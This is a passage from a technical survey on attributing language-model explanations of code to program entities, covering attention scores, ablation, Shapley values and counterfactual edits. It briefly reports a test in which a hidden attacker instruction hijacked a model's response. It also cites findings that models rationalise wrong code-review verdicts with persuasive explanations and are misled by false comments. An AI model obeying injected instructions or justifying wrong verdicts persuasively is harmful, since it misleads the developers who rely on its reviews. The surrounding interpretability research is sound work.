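| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights worked better than those the simple network learned, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were mostly much worse, often worse than equal weights. The exception was anaemia, where a few words tend to reveal the diagnosis and the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original ones.

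But on long film reviews, the adversary's attention weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.693, and its F1 was still 0.905. Two trained models can therefore give nearly the same answers with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this is a reason for caution if someone wants to use attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction, though they also found that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

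The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. For linking explanations to code, both support treating attention as a clue to which tokens matter, but not as a measurement of influence. Words with high weights are useful across a whole dataset, but this doesn't show what determined a single output. Neither paper tested a transformer, whose many attention heads provide more information but require choosing which ones to use.

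*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the problem in a newer language model by telling it not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper concludes that attention weights show where information is routed but don't directly indicate whether the model uses it. However, the attention figures are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads might still have behaved differently.

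### AT2: learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that heads do different jobs. In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report on an American football game and lists the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. One head in layer 19 attends to the right numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. Averaging mixes all of them. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for every head h in every layer l, and calculates

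score(E) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(P, E)

where Aₗₕ(P, E) is the pooled weight from before, averaged over the tokens of the phrase and summed over those of the entity. If all coefficients are equal, the score ranks entities exactly as plain averaging does. Training starts from there and raises or lowers each coefficient.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues train AT2 to predict the effect of ablation. They take a prompt and a sentence the model wrote in response, hide each token of the source text with probability one half, and record the new probability of the sentence. To hide a token, they set attention to it to zero in every head and layer. For each set of hidden tokens, AT2 predicts the result by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the recorded probabilities.

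This takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 examples with 32 ablations each), but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new sentence afterwards takes less than half as long as a single run, even if the weights have to be recomputed. Measuring ablations for each new sentence would take at least 32 runs for similar accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and questions about documents, and with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on tracing answers back to the model's written reasoning. They measured how far the log-probability of the sentence dropped when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text. They also hid random sets of text and checked whether the summed scores correctly ranked the resulting probabilities.

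AT2 did better than both plain averaging and gradients, and about as well as measuring many ablations for each example. Its advantage over averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did poorly. In the football example, averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 selected tokens related to the field goals. Averaging had worked well for some models in earlier research, so a user can't know in advance whether it will work for a given model. AT2's performance changed little whether its coefficients came from examples of the task itself or from a general collection of instructions.

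These results address part of the 2019 criticism by showing that attention weights can predict the effect of removing text, once someone has measured which heads to rely on. AT2 can't correct for flaws in ablation itself, because it learns from ablations and both tests of its accuracy also use them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two further limitations. The first is that AT2 scores a group of tokens by adding up their individual scores, so it can't represent effects that depend on a combination of tokens. In `read_item`, the `>` is wrong only because `limit` is the length of the list, so hiding either piece of code might have much the same effect as hiding both. The second is that attention contributes to the whole prediction, including words that the model gave a high probability but didn't write. Suppose the model gives "limit" a probability of 0.5 and "len(items)" a probability of 0.4,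 and then writes "limit". Some of the attention at that point may have gone to code that made "len(items)" likely.

### Testing AT2 on code

The evaluation of AT2 used prose, with whole sentences as targets. Before relying on it to link "limit" or "the final line" to program entities, an experimenter would have to repeat the evaluation with explanations of code. The programs should differ from those used in training. For each phrase, the experimenter would hide random sets of program entities, keep the verdict and the earlier words of the explanation fixed, and check whether the AT2 scores predict how the probability of the phrase changes. If the model copied a name from those earlier words, every code entity should get a low score.

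The scores should also outperform simple baselines. These include plain averaging, the length of the entity (since sums favour long statements), and whether the phrase contains the entity's name. If the phrase is "limit", always picking the variable `limit` may work quite well, so attention would be useful only if it did better, for instance by finding the right occurrence.

Variables that occur more than once need a separate test. If one `index` in `read_item` is hidden, the model can still get the name from the other two, so each occurrence may seem unimportant even though the three together matter. A tool could add the three scores, but the sum would be reliable only if it matched the effect of hiding all three together.

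Showing influence on the verdict requires another test, using the weights from the point where the model writes "defective" and the probability of that word as the target. Coefficients learned from full sentences may not suit a one-word verdict, which can depend on details spread across the program. If they don't, someone has to train new ones on verdicts about code, which would probably take thousands of programs and about 64,000 more runs of the model.

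All these methods need access to the model's internals. Plain averaging needs the attention weights, the measure by Kobayashi and colleagues also needs the value vectors, and AT2 has to mask tokens during training. They work with openly available models such as Llama, but not through a service that returns only text, so a developer who asks GPT-5.4 about a vulnerability can't score its explanation this way. Even with an open model, fast implementations of attention such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights, so a tool has to recompute the ones it needs from saved intermediate vectors.

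## Scoring links by removing parts of the program

AT2, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses attention weights to predict the effect of hiding part of the input. An experimenter can also measure this effect directly by removing a program entity from the code and checking how much less likely the model becomes to write the phrase.

### The basic score

For a phrase and a program entity E, the score is

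s(E) = log P(phrase | code, verdict, earlier words) − log P(phrase | code without E, verdict, earlier words)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines the same difference for whole answers and calls it the leave-one-out error. The experimenter gives the model the altered code followed by the original verdict and explanation, and reads off the probability of each token in the phrase, so the model doesn't have to generate anything new. In an invented example, the phrase "the final line" has a probability of 0.40 with the full code of `read_item` and 0.02 without `return items[index]`. The phrase is 20 times as likely with the statement as without it, so the score is log 20, or about 3.0. A score of 0 means that removing the entity made no difference, and a negative score means that the entity made the phrase less likely. To measure influence on the verdict, the experimenter scores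 "defective" instead of the phrase and leaves out the explanation.

A single run gives the probabilities of all the words in the explanation, so every phrase can share the same runs. Scoring takes one run for each entity plus one for the full program. To speed this up, Liu and colleagues reuse the stored computation for everything before the removed part, which made scoring about 1.6 times as fast. They also remove whole paragraphs first and then test only the sentences in the paragraphs that mattered most. A third method is to use a smaller model from the same family for scoring. With Llama models answering questions about Wikipedia articles, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.

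The second shortcut suits programs because their statements are already grouped into blocks. The third is riskier for an audit because two models can agree about most sentences and still differ on the one phrase whose origin is in doubt. Liu and colleagues also tested only question answering, not code.

### When the model copies from its own explanation

The explanation of `read_item` uses the word "limit" twice. Suppose that removing the variable `limit` from the code lowers the probability of the first "limit" from 0.50 to 0.01, and that of the second from 0.95 to 0.90. The scores are 3.9 and 0.05. The second score is close to zero because the model can copy the name from "The check compares index with limit", which is still in its context. A tool using these scores would show almost no link between "when index equals limit" and the variable, although the model would probably not have mentioned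 `limit` if the variable had not been in the code.

In an example from *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a model reads about a person born in 1990 and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no link to the source text, because the model can write it from the first sentence alone.

One remedy is to trace influence through the explanation as well. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a graph in which both the prompt and the words already generated can influence each new word, and adds up the influence along its paths. In the example, one path would lead from the variable to the first "limit" and then to the second. *Tokengeist* (2026) does something similar for conversations with several turns. Across four models, scoring everything in a single pass found 11–38% of the sources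 behind a statement, while tracing backwards from turn to turn found 82–94%. The gap is probably smaller within a short explanation of code, but it has the same cause.

Scoring the whole explanation at once doesn't solve the problem, because by the chain rule the total is the sum of the phrases' scores, each calculated given the words before it. The variable `limit` would get a high total, but nearly all of it would come from the first mention.

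The experimenter can instead remove the entity and let the model write a new explanation, starting from the same verdict. If 70 of 100 explanations of the full program mention a read past the end, but only 15 of 100 do so without the final line, that line strongly influences whether the model makes this claim. The comparison includes any influence the line has through earlier words in the explanation, and the method works with services that return only text. However, it takes many more runs, and the new explanations will be worded differently, so someone has to decide which sentences make the same claim. The result also applies to a claim the model tends to make, not to a specific phrase in one explanation.

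### Two cues that can replace each other

Removing one entity at a time fails when the program contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a longer version of `read_item` makes the faulty comparison in two places, A and B, and the model answers "defective" if either one is present. Let v be 1 if the answer is "defective" and 0 otherwise. When A is removed, B is still there, so v stays at 1 and A scores 1 − 1 = 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. A and B therefore get the same score as irrelevant code, even though removing both changes the answer.

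*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same failure for training data. If two copyright owners hold nearly identical data, removing only one owner's data changes little, so neither would receive royalties, even if the data were important.

The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a group's earnings among its members. It considers every order in which the entities could be added to an empty program and averages what each entity contributes when its turn comes. Here there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds nothing. Each comparison therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. For n entities, the formula is

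φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of entities that don't include i. To score a phrase, v(S) would be the log-probability of the phrase when only the entities in S remain.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists the properties that make this rule attractive. The values add up to the total effect, entities that always contribute equally get equal values, and an entity that never contributes gets zero. But a Shapley value is still an average, and different situations can have the same average. For the original `read_item`, suppose the model answers "defective" only if it sees both the `>` and the assignment to `limit`:

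| What the model sees | v if either cue is enough | v if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *Leave-one-out score of each cue* | 0 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of each cue* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, even though changing the verdict requires removing both cues in one case and only one in the other. The leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, so it makes sense to calculate both kinds of score and, for a few important entities, to report the four values of v.

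Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A function with 20 statements has 2²⁰ (over a million) combinations to run, so in practice tools test a random sample of them.

### ContextCite: estimating scores from random removals

ContextCite is a cheaper way to learn from combinations. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and then:

1. removes each source with a probability of one half, and repeats this to get, say, 32 versions of the context;
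2. records the probability p of the chosen statement for each version, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p));
3. fits a linear model that predicts this number from the sources that remain.

The conversion in the second step, called the logit, is there because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward for a linear model to predict. The fitted model has the form

ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

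where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights wᵢ are the attribution scores. To find them, ContextCite minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. This method, known as LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If k sources out of d matter, the number of versions required grows roughly with k · log d. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response.

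Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used the same two measures as for AT2, both of which rely on removing text. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores. Using more versions, up to 256, could improve it further.

In a test with a more independent answer, the context included an attacker's hidden instruction that changed the model's response. ContextCite gave this instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. However, some test sets were tiny (one had 20 examples and another had 22), and a hidden instruction that takes over a response has much more influence than most lines of code.

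One advantage of the method for explanations is that the same 32 runs can score every phrase. But when Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources, the scores ranked the effects of random removals less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Both are probably true of code as well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear model to fail when several sources contain the same information. In the example with two faulty comparisons, fitting the linear model directly to v, without the logit or the penalty, gives each comparison a weight of 0.5. The model then predicts 0.25 with neither comparison, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1. The problem gets worse with more copies. If a variable occurs five times and any one occurrence is enough, each gets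 a weight of only 1/16, which the penalty could easily reduce to zero, whereas the Shapley value would be 1/5. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few versions to check the predictions before trusting the scores.

### FeatureSHAP: removing blocks of code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to code with a tool called FeatureSHAP. For code summaries, the tool uses a parser to split a function into its declaration and its top-level statements. `read_item` would become four blocks: the `def` line, the assignment to `limit`, the `if` statement including `return None`, and the last line. FeatureSHAP removes combinations of blocks and has the model summarise what is left. It then measures how similar each new summary is to the original using BERTScore, which compares learned representations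 of the words. The tool estimates a Shapley value for each block from these similarities and scales the values to add up to 1.

This needs only the model's text output, so it also works with closed models. But the scores apply to the whole summary, so FeatureSHAP can show that the `if` block matters but not which phrase it matters to. It also can't separate the `>` from the rest of the block. If removing a block changed one crucial word in a long summary, the similarity might barely change.

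To test the tool, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant material into the input, which should get a score near zero. They used either a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, or a block from a different program. To be sure the insertion was irrelevant, they kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same. For code summaries, the nonsense sentences' average scores ranged from 0.017 to 0.049 across the four models, and their median score was 0 for every model. Randomly assigned scores averaged 0.173 to 0.194.

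These results provide little evidence about whether FeatureSHAP ranks the *relevant* code correctly. In every case that Vitale and colleagues kept, removing the insertion from the full program has no effect on the output. A leave-one-out score would therefore always be exactly 0 and pass the test perfectly, even though it can miss both of two redundant cues. Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the prompt and the output, without removing anything. For blocks from other programs, its average scores in the summary task were 0.022 to 0.031, and FeatureSHAP's were 0.017 to 0.035. Statistical tests favored FeatureSHAP for three of the four models, but GPT-5-mini's scores show that a method can do well on this test without measuring influence.

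Of the dataset's 846 Python functions, only 159 to 284 remained in the test after the researchers added a nonsense sentence. They had excluded about 6% for having too many blocks. For most of the others, then, a sentence unrelated to the code changed the wording of the summary at least slightly. A useful further test would be to see what scores the nonsense sentences get in these discarded cases.

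Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people, nearly half of them PhD students, who each rated six examples. The median rating was 4 out of 5, both for whether the highlighted parts mattered most to the output and for usefulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, the first rating measures only plausibility. One participant suggested linking individual pieces of text to pieces of code, which a score for the whole summary can't do.

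### CodeQ: searching for a set of tokens that is enough

Instead of starting with the full program and removing things, one can start with nothing and add tokens until the model makes the same prediction. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, do this with a method called CodeQ. To explain why a model wrote a token w, CodeQ tries every earlier token on its own and keeps the one that makes w most likely. It then looks for the best token to add to the first, and so on:

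next token = the j that maximises P(w | tokens chosen so far, plus j)

The resulting set is sufficient for the prediction but may not be the smallest such set, because the search looks only one step ahead. In one example, the tokens that explain an `else` include `if`, `self`, `=` and a line break.

If two cues are redundant, this search can stop after finding one and leave the other out of the explanation. If the model needs two cues together, neither may help much on its own, so the search could pick unrelated tokens first.

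Training text rarely consists of a few disconnected tokens, so a language model's predictions for such input may be erratic. Khati and colleagues therefore trained their models further on text with randomly missing tokens. This makes the predictions more stable, but the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original. The study used two small models, one with 110 million parameters that completes Python code and one with 400 million that writes Java tests. CodeQ explains generated code, but the search would work the same way for a word in a natural-language explanation.

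A list of tokens is hard to read, so CodeQ groups them into categories such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and combines the results from thousands of outputs. Khati and colleagues report that this roughly halves the entropy of the explanations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 18–21 bits to about 10. They take this as evidence that the categories capture real patterns. But merging items into groups never increases entropy, and even arbitrary groups would usually reduce it, so a comparison with random categories would be more convincing.

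They also conclude that the Python model relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic, because structural tokens appear in the explanations far more often than loops or conditionals. But these are raw counts, and code contains more punctuation than loops. In one set of prompts, the median probability linked to loop tokens was higher than for punctuation (0.092 vs. 0.058).

In a separate study, also with 37 people, participants marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. Khati and colleagues measured the overlap with CodeQ's choices by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for tests. The participants were guessing how the model works, so the low overlap doesn't show that CodeQ was wrong.

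### Removing code can break the program

Removing a sentence from an article usually leaves a readable article. Removing a statement from a program often leaves something that can't run. Here is `read_item` without the assignment to `limit`:

```python
def read_item(items, index):
    if index > limit:
        return None
    return items[index]
```

Unless `limit` exists elsewhere in the file, the name is now undefined and the function stops with an error at the comparison. A model used to find defects will probably detect this error. It may still answer "defective", but for a new reason, so the assignment would score near zero for the verdict even if it determined the verdict in the original program. The phrase "reads past the end of items" could become much less likely, because the model may describe the undefined name instead. The assignment's score for that phrase would then combine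 its original influence with the effect of the new error.

This problem is milder in prose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a text in which removing the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John instead. Such dependencies are common in code. FeatureSHAP splits `read_item` into four blocks, and there are 16 ways to keep or remove them. Only five leave a function that Python can parse and that has no undefined names. Both ContextCite and FeatureSHAP would base most of their scores for this function on broken programs.

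This may also inflate the scores of declarations. In one of the survey examples, the summary was about creating an instance, and FeatureSHAP gave 45.53% of the total to the line that declares the function `create_instance`. The name probably mattered, but removing the line also turns the rest of the function into a fragment, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

Another option is to mask code instead of deleting it. The simplest way is to replace it with a visible placeholder such as `limit = ...`. In Python, though, `...` is a real value, so the program fails when it compares a number with `limit`. A model may also react to the placeholder itself, for example by describing the code as unfinished. Blocking attention to the hidden tokens, as AT2 does, keeps every other token in its original position, but the model still gets a comparison with `limit` without its definition.

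A third option is to replace the code with something neutral that keeps the program valid. One could delete the assignment and make `limit` a parameter:

```python
def read_item(items, index, limit):
    if index > limit:
        return None
    return items[index]
```

The name is now defined, but nothing shows that it is the length of the list. If "reads past the end" becomes less likely, the missing definition is a more plausible cause than it was when the program was broken. The replacement isn't completely neutral, though, because the model may start generating text about what callers pass as `limit`. Setting `limit = 0` would also keep the program valid, but the function would then return `None` for every index above 0, which is a new defect. Because the score depends on the replacement, it helps to try several and check whether the ranking of the entities stays the same.

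Neutral replacement looks like the best of the three for most purposes, though someone has to write or generate the replacements. It is still unclear how much difference it makes in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders only as a possibility, and Vitale and colleagues leave for future work both masking that respects the syntax tree and replacements that preserve meaning.

Discarding the broken versions leaves out a comparison that Shapley values need. In the five valid versions of `read_item`, the `if` statement never appears without the assignment to `limit`, so an experimenter can't measure what the `if` statement contributes without that assignment. To compute Shapley values without running broken programs, the experimenter has to treat the two as one entity or replace the assignment instead of removing it.

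## Testing links by editing the program

Deletion shows whether the model would give the same answer without a piece of code. A counterfactual edit, which puts different but still natural code in its place, shows whether the model would give the same answer if that code did something else. For the guard in `read_item`, the `if` statement that returns `None`, the two tests should give opposite results. Deleting the guard leaves this function:

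```python
def read_item(items, index):
    limit = len(items)
    return items[index]
```

Deleting the guard leaves a valid program, unlike deletions that leave a name undefined. The function now fails for every index from the length of the list upwards, whereas the original failed only when the index equalled the length. A model that judges code well will still answer "defective", so the guard's measured effect on the verdict is about zero and it looks irrelevant. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes the guard, and the same model should then answer "correct".

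Deleting the guard shows whether the model would flag a function with no guard. It can't show that the guard is at fault, because a missing check is at least as bad as a wrong one. Someone who reads "The check compares index with limit using >" wants to know whether the model would still flag the function if the comparison were correct.

### Searching for an edit that changes the verdict

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, developed a way to find such edits automatically. Let P be the program, π(P) the edited program, M the model's prediction and G the true answer. An edit counts as a counterfactual explanation if it meets three criteria:

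1. M(π(P)) ≠ M(P), so the prediction changes;
2. G(π(P)) ≠ G(P), so the true answer changes as well;
3. π(P) is natural, meaning that it could have come from the same distribution as the programs the model learned from.

These edits must change the correct answer, unlike adversarial examples, which fool a model while the correct answer stays the same. The edits should also be natural, because a model's response to nonsense, such as a function that returns `await 5`, reveals little about its response to real code.

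The search can't check the true answer because it has no access to it. Cito and colleagues argue that for an accurate model the first two criteria nearly coincide. If an edit that clearly shouldn't matter changes the prediction, they take it as a hint that the original prediction was wrong. For an audit, though, the second criterion is too strict. If renaming `limit` changed the verdict to "correct", the edit would fail that criterion, even though it would show that the name influenced the verdict. It seems better to keep the edit and record whether the true answer changed.

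The search starts with single tokens. It hides a token and uses a masked language model, which fills gaps based on the text on both sides, to generate plausible replacements. It then runs the classifier on each edited program and records every replacement that changes the prediction. If no replacement for a token changes the prediction, the search can combine that token with a second, and later a third, always extending the most promising set. The search changes all occurrences of a name together because engineers in a preliminary study said that changing only one was neither useful nor plausible.

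Facebook used the method on three classifiers that review code changes. The classifiers predict whether a change will slow the software down, whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and whether it could spread untrusted data. In one illustration, a developer replaces the optimised call `genStoreHandle` with the general `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. The model no longer predicts a slowdown if the new call is `genSimple`, so the developer can ignore the other added lines.

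The user study had only three participants, all engineers or research scientists at Facebook. They saw 30 predictions by the first two classifiers together with the edits. They correctly told true alarms from false ones in 26 cases (86%) and found the edits useful in 25 (83%). Cito and colleagues report no comparison with people who saw the predictions alone, so it is unclear how much the edits helped. Some edits called methods that didn't exist, which made them less useful, but participants also treated absurd edits as a sign of a false alarm.

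For the third classifier, experts had explained in writing why certain code changes were risky. Two of the researchers mapped these reasons to tokens and counted a match if at least half of the tokens overlapped with those in an edit. At least one of the top five edits matched for 10 of 11 code changes, but the researchers had started with 30 and kept only those for which the search found an edit of at most five tokens. A method that deletes tokens found no explanation for four of the 11. The researchers compared the two methods first by agreement with the experts and then by brevity. Replacing tokens won or tied in 10 cases, and deleting them did so in two. The experts were explaining the code, not the classifier, so these results are evidence that the edits are plausible explanations.

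The search also found many alternative edits, including 124 for one code change. Each edit changes the prediction, so a tool that displays only one could give the impression that the model relied on a single piece of code.

### What each kind of edit should change

A *behaviour-preserving edit* leaves what the program does unchanged, while a *behaviour-changing edit* alters it. Renaming `limit` to `item_count` preserves behaviour, so the model should still answer "defective" and make the same claim with the new name. Rewriting `index > limit` as `limit < index` also preserves behaviour, so the explanation should change at most in its comparison symbol and the order of the names. Changing `>` to `>=` changes behaviour, and the explanation should no longer claim that the function reads past the end.

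An edit that changes the program's behaviour shouldn't change every claim in the explanation. If the guard returns `-1` instead of `None`, the function returns a different value for some indices, but it still reads past the end when `index` equals `limit`. Phrases about the return value should change, and the phrase about the final line should stay.

The new name also matters. Suppose the experimenter renames `limit` to `last_index` but still sets it to `len(items)`. The comparison `index > last_index` would be right if the name were accurate, so a model that now answers "correct" has relied on the name instead of the assignment. A neutral name like `v1` wouldn't reveal this. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. It also cites earlier experiments in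 which misleading names reduced code models' performance more than random names did. A report that renaming changed the verdict is therefore incomplete without the new name.

### Names, dead code and misleading comments

Many studies have made behaviour-preserving edits to see how much models depend on text that doesn't affect execution. In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models to predict the output of Python functions. They used 800 synthetic problems from the CRUXEval benchmark and 479 problems based on human solutions from LiveCodeBench, and ran every edited program to check that it still worked. The table shows the average loss of accuracy from the edits, in percentage points, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

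| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic names | 2.38 | 8.20 | 4.56 |
| Conditions rewritten in an equivalent form | 1.47 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Irrelevant or unreachable code | 7.99 | 3.89 | 6.46 |
| Misleading comments | 11.98 | 15.96 | 13.47 |
| Plausible but false hints about the answer | 7.09 | 17.83 | 11.11 |

Generic names lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval because LiveCodeBench's functions originally had meaningful names, while CRUXEval calls every function `f`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost over 16 points on LiveCodeBench. Misleading comments lowered scores more than renaming did, even though an interpreter ignores comments.

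Telling the models to ignore the comments barely helped. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without misleading comments, 39.7% with them, and 41.8% when told to ignore them. When it also reasoned step by step, it scored 82.1%, compared with 92.1% when it reasoned about the clean code. Models trained to reason at length mostly resisted the comments, but on the same benchmark, false hints lowered o3-mini's score by 28.4 points at its highest reasoning setting. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may be more robust.

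Misleading comments also arise in ordinary work. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generated from buggy code can reinforce the incorrect behaviour and so mislead models that repair the code.

These studies measure answers and repairs, whereas Lu and colleagues measured explanations. They scored how well models reasoned about a vulnerability before and after edits that left it in place. The reasoning score fell by an average of 26.7%, or 14.5% when the prompt included guidance based on a standard catalogue of weaknesses. So a model's explanation may get worse after an edit even if its verdict stays the same.

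Research on summaries has produced less consistent results. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, replaced all function names and internal variable names with random ones. A language model then rated the new summaries from 0 to 4. The average for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell only from 2.78 to 2.71, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 2.70 to 2.59. After fine-tuning on the task, the same models' scores fell much more, from 2.83 to 2.40 and from 2.85 to 2.36. The fine-tuned models may have learned to build summaries from names. Adding information about the program's structure through a separate trained module reduced the loss to 0.01 and 0.05 points.

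Individual summaries can change a lot even when the average loss is small. In an example from Chen and colleagues, renaming the variable `price` to `efg` changed a summary's description of the code from computing a final price to retrieving "a random parameter". The ratings also measure quality, so they wouldn't show when one accurate claim replaced another.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found larger effects on whole Python classes. After renaming, the score for GPT-4o's class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On competitive-programming solutions, where variable names are typically two letters long, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had its original names, but after renaming it described updates to a grid line by line.

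That may not be a mistake, because the names described the program's purpose, and without them a cautious summary may be the best available. A behaviour-preserving edit can therefore legitimately change a claim about purpose. A claim about reading past the end of a list should be more stable, because the assignment, the comparison and the final line are enough to establish it.

Dead code mattered less in an older test of summaries. In *Understanding Code Semantics*, Mondal, Lodha and colleagues (2023) added unreachable code after the `return` statements of Python functions. The score of CodeT5-base, a small early model, fell from 20.0 to 19.8 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Renaming lowered it to 12.8, though some of that drop may be only because the reference summaries share words with the original names.

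### Explanations that stay the same when they shouldn't

If an edit changes the behaviour that a phrase describes but the model still writes the same phrase, it probably didn't base the phrase on the edited code. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making small changes to statements, values and conditions. One function returned the first element of a heap, which is the smallest. After the researchers changed it to return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that the function "returns the smallest element in the heap".

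On 150 edited versions of 50 human-written Python programs, GPT-4's summaries reflected the change in 49.3% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 85.3%. For edits that changed a condition, the type closest to swapping `>` and `>=`, the rates were 44% and 88%. These programs were mostly single functions. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4 and synthetic programs, the rate was 76.5% for single functions but 17.3% for programs with several classes and threads. GPT-5.2 hasn't been tested on these harder programs.

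Khatib and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure, which affect links differently. Sometimes the summary describes the old behaviour. For one hash table, GPT-4 wrote that the load factor was "size divided by capacity" after the researchers had replaced the division with multiplication. The phrase refers to the edited expression but seems to come from the model's knowledge of hash tables. In other cases, the summary is too general to mention the changed detail and remains true of both programs. Such a summary doesn't show that the model ignored the edited code, because no phrase makes a claim about it.

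Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, tested four older models on both kinds of edit. An embedding model rated the summaries from before and after an edit as about 0.9 similar in meaning, whether the edit preserved the program's behaviour or changed it. When the researchers negated both conditions in a test for prime numbers, Code Llama still described it as a test for primes, although the code now rejected every number from 2 upwards. But the averages may exaggerate the problem, because two summaries that differ by one decisive word can score as nearly identical.

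### From a changed output to a link

Suppose an experimenter changes `>` to `>=`, the verdict becomes "correct", and the sentence about reading past the end disappears. Concluding that the operator is linked to the phrase "using >" takes several premises:

1. The output changed by more than it varies between repeated runs on the same program.
2. The model reacted to the new comparison and not to a side effect of the edit.
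3. The new explanation drops the claim and doesn't merely reword it.
4. The edit affected the phrase itself, not just the verdict that the phrase justifies.
5. Editing some other program entity wouldn't have had the same effect.

The first two establish that the operator influenced the output. The third establishes that it influenced the claim, and the fourth is needed to show that it influenced the wording. The last matters only for the stronger conclusion that the model attributes the fault to the operator alone.

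The fourth premise is hard to test by repairing the function. An experimenter can insert the verdict "defective" after the repaired function and measure the probability of the old phrase, but the model then has to justify a false verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more and rationalise wrong decisions with persuasive explanations. Rewriting the comparison as the equivalent `limit < index` avoids this problem because the function is still defective. If the explanation then changes from "using >" to "using <", the operator in the code influenced that part of the explanation.

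Overcriticism can also hide a real link. If the model still outputs "defective" after the repair, the new explanation may give a different reason, such as the missing check for `items` being `None`. The experimenter has to read that explanation before concluding that the operator made no difference.

The fifth premise fails for `read_item`, because a second edit also repairs the function:

```python
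def read_item(items, index):
    limit = len(items) - 1
    if index > limit:
        return None
    return items[index]
```

For a list of three items, `limit` is now 2, so the guard catches index 3. A model that judges the code correctly will change its verdict after either repair, so both the assignment and the comparison pass the test. The original explanation mentions only the comparison. It isn't wrong, but the test gives no reason to prefer the comparison over the assignment. The defect is a mismatch between the two lines, as becomes clear when the experimenter combines the edits:

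| | `index > limit` | `index >= limit` |
|---|---|---|
| `limit = len(items)` | defective: reads past the end | correct |
| `limit = len(items) - 1` | correct | defective: never returns the last item |

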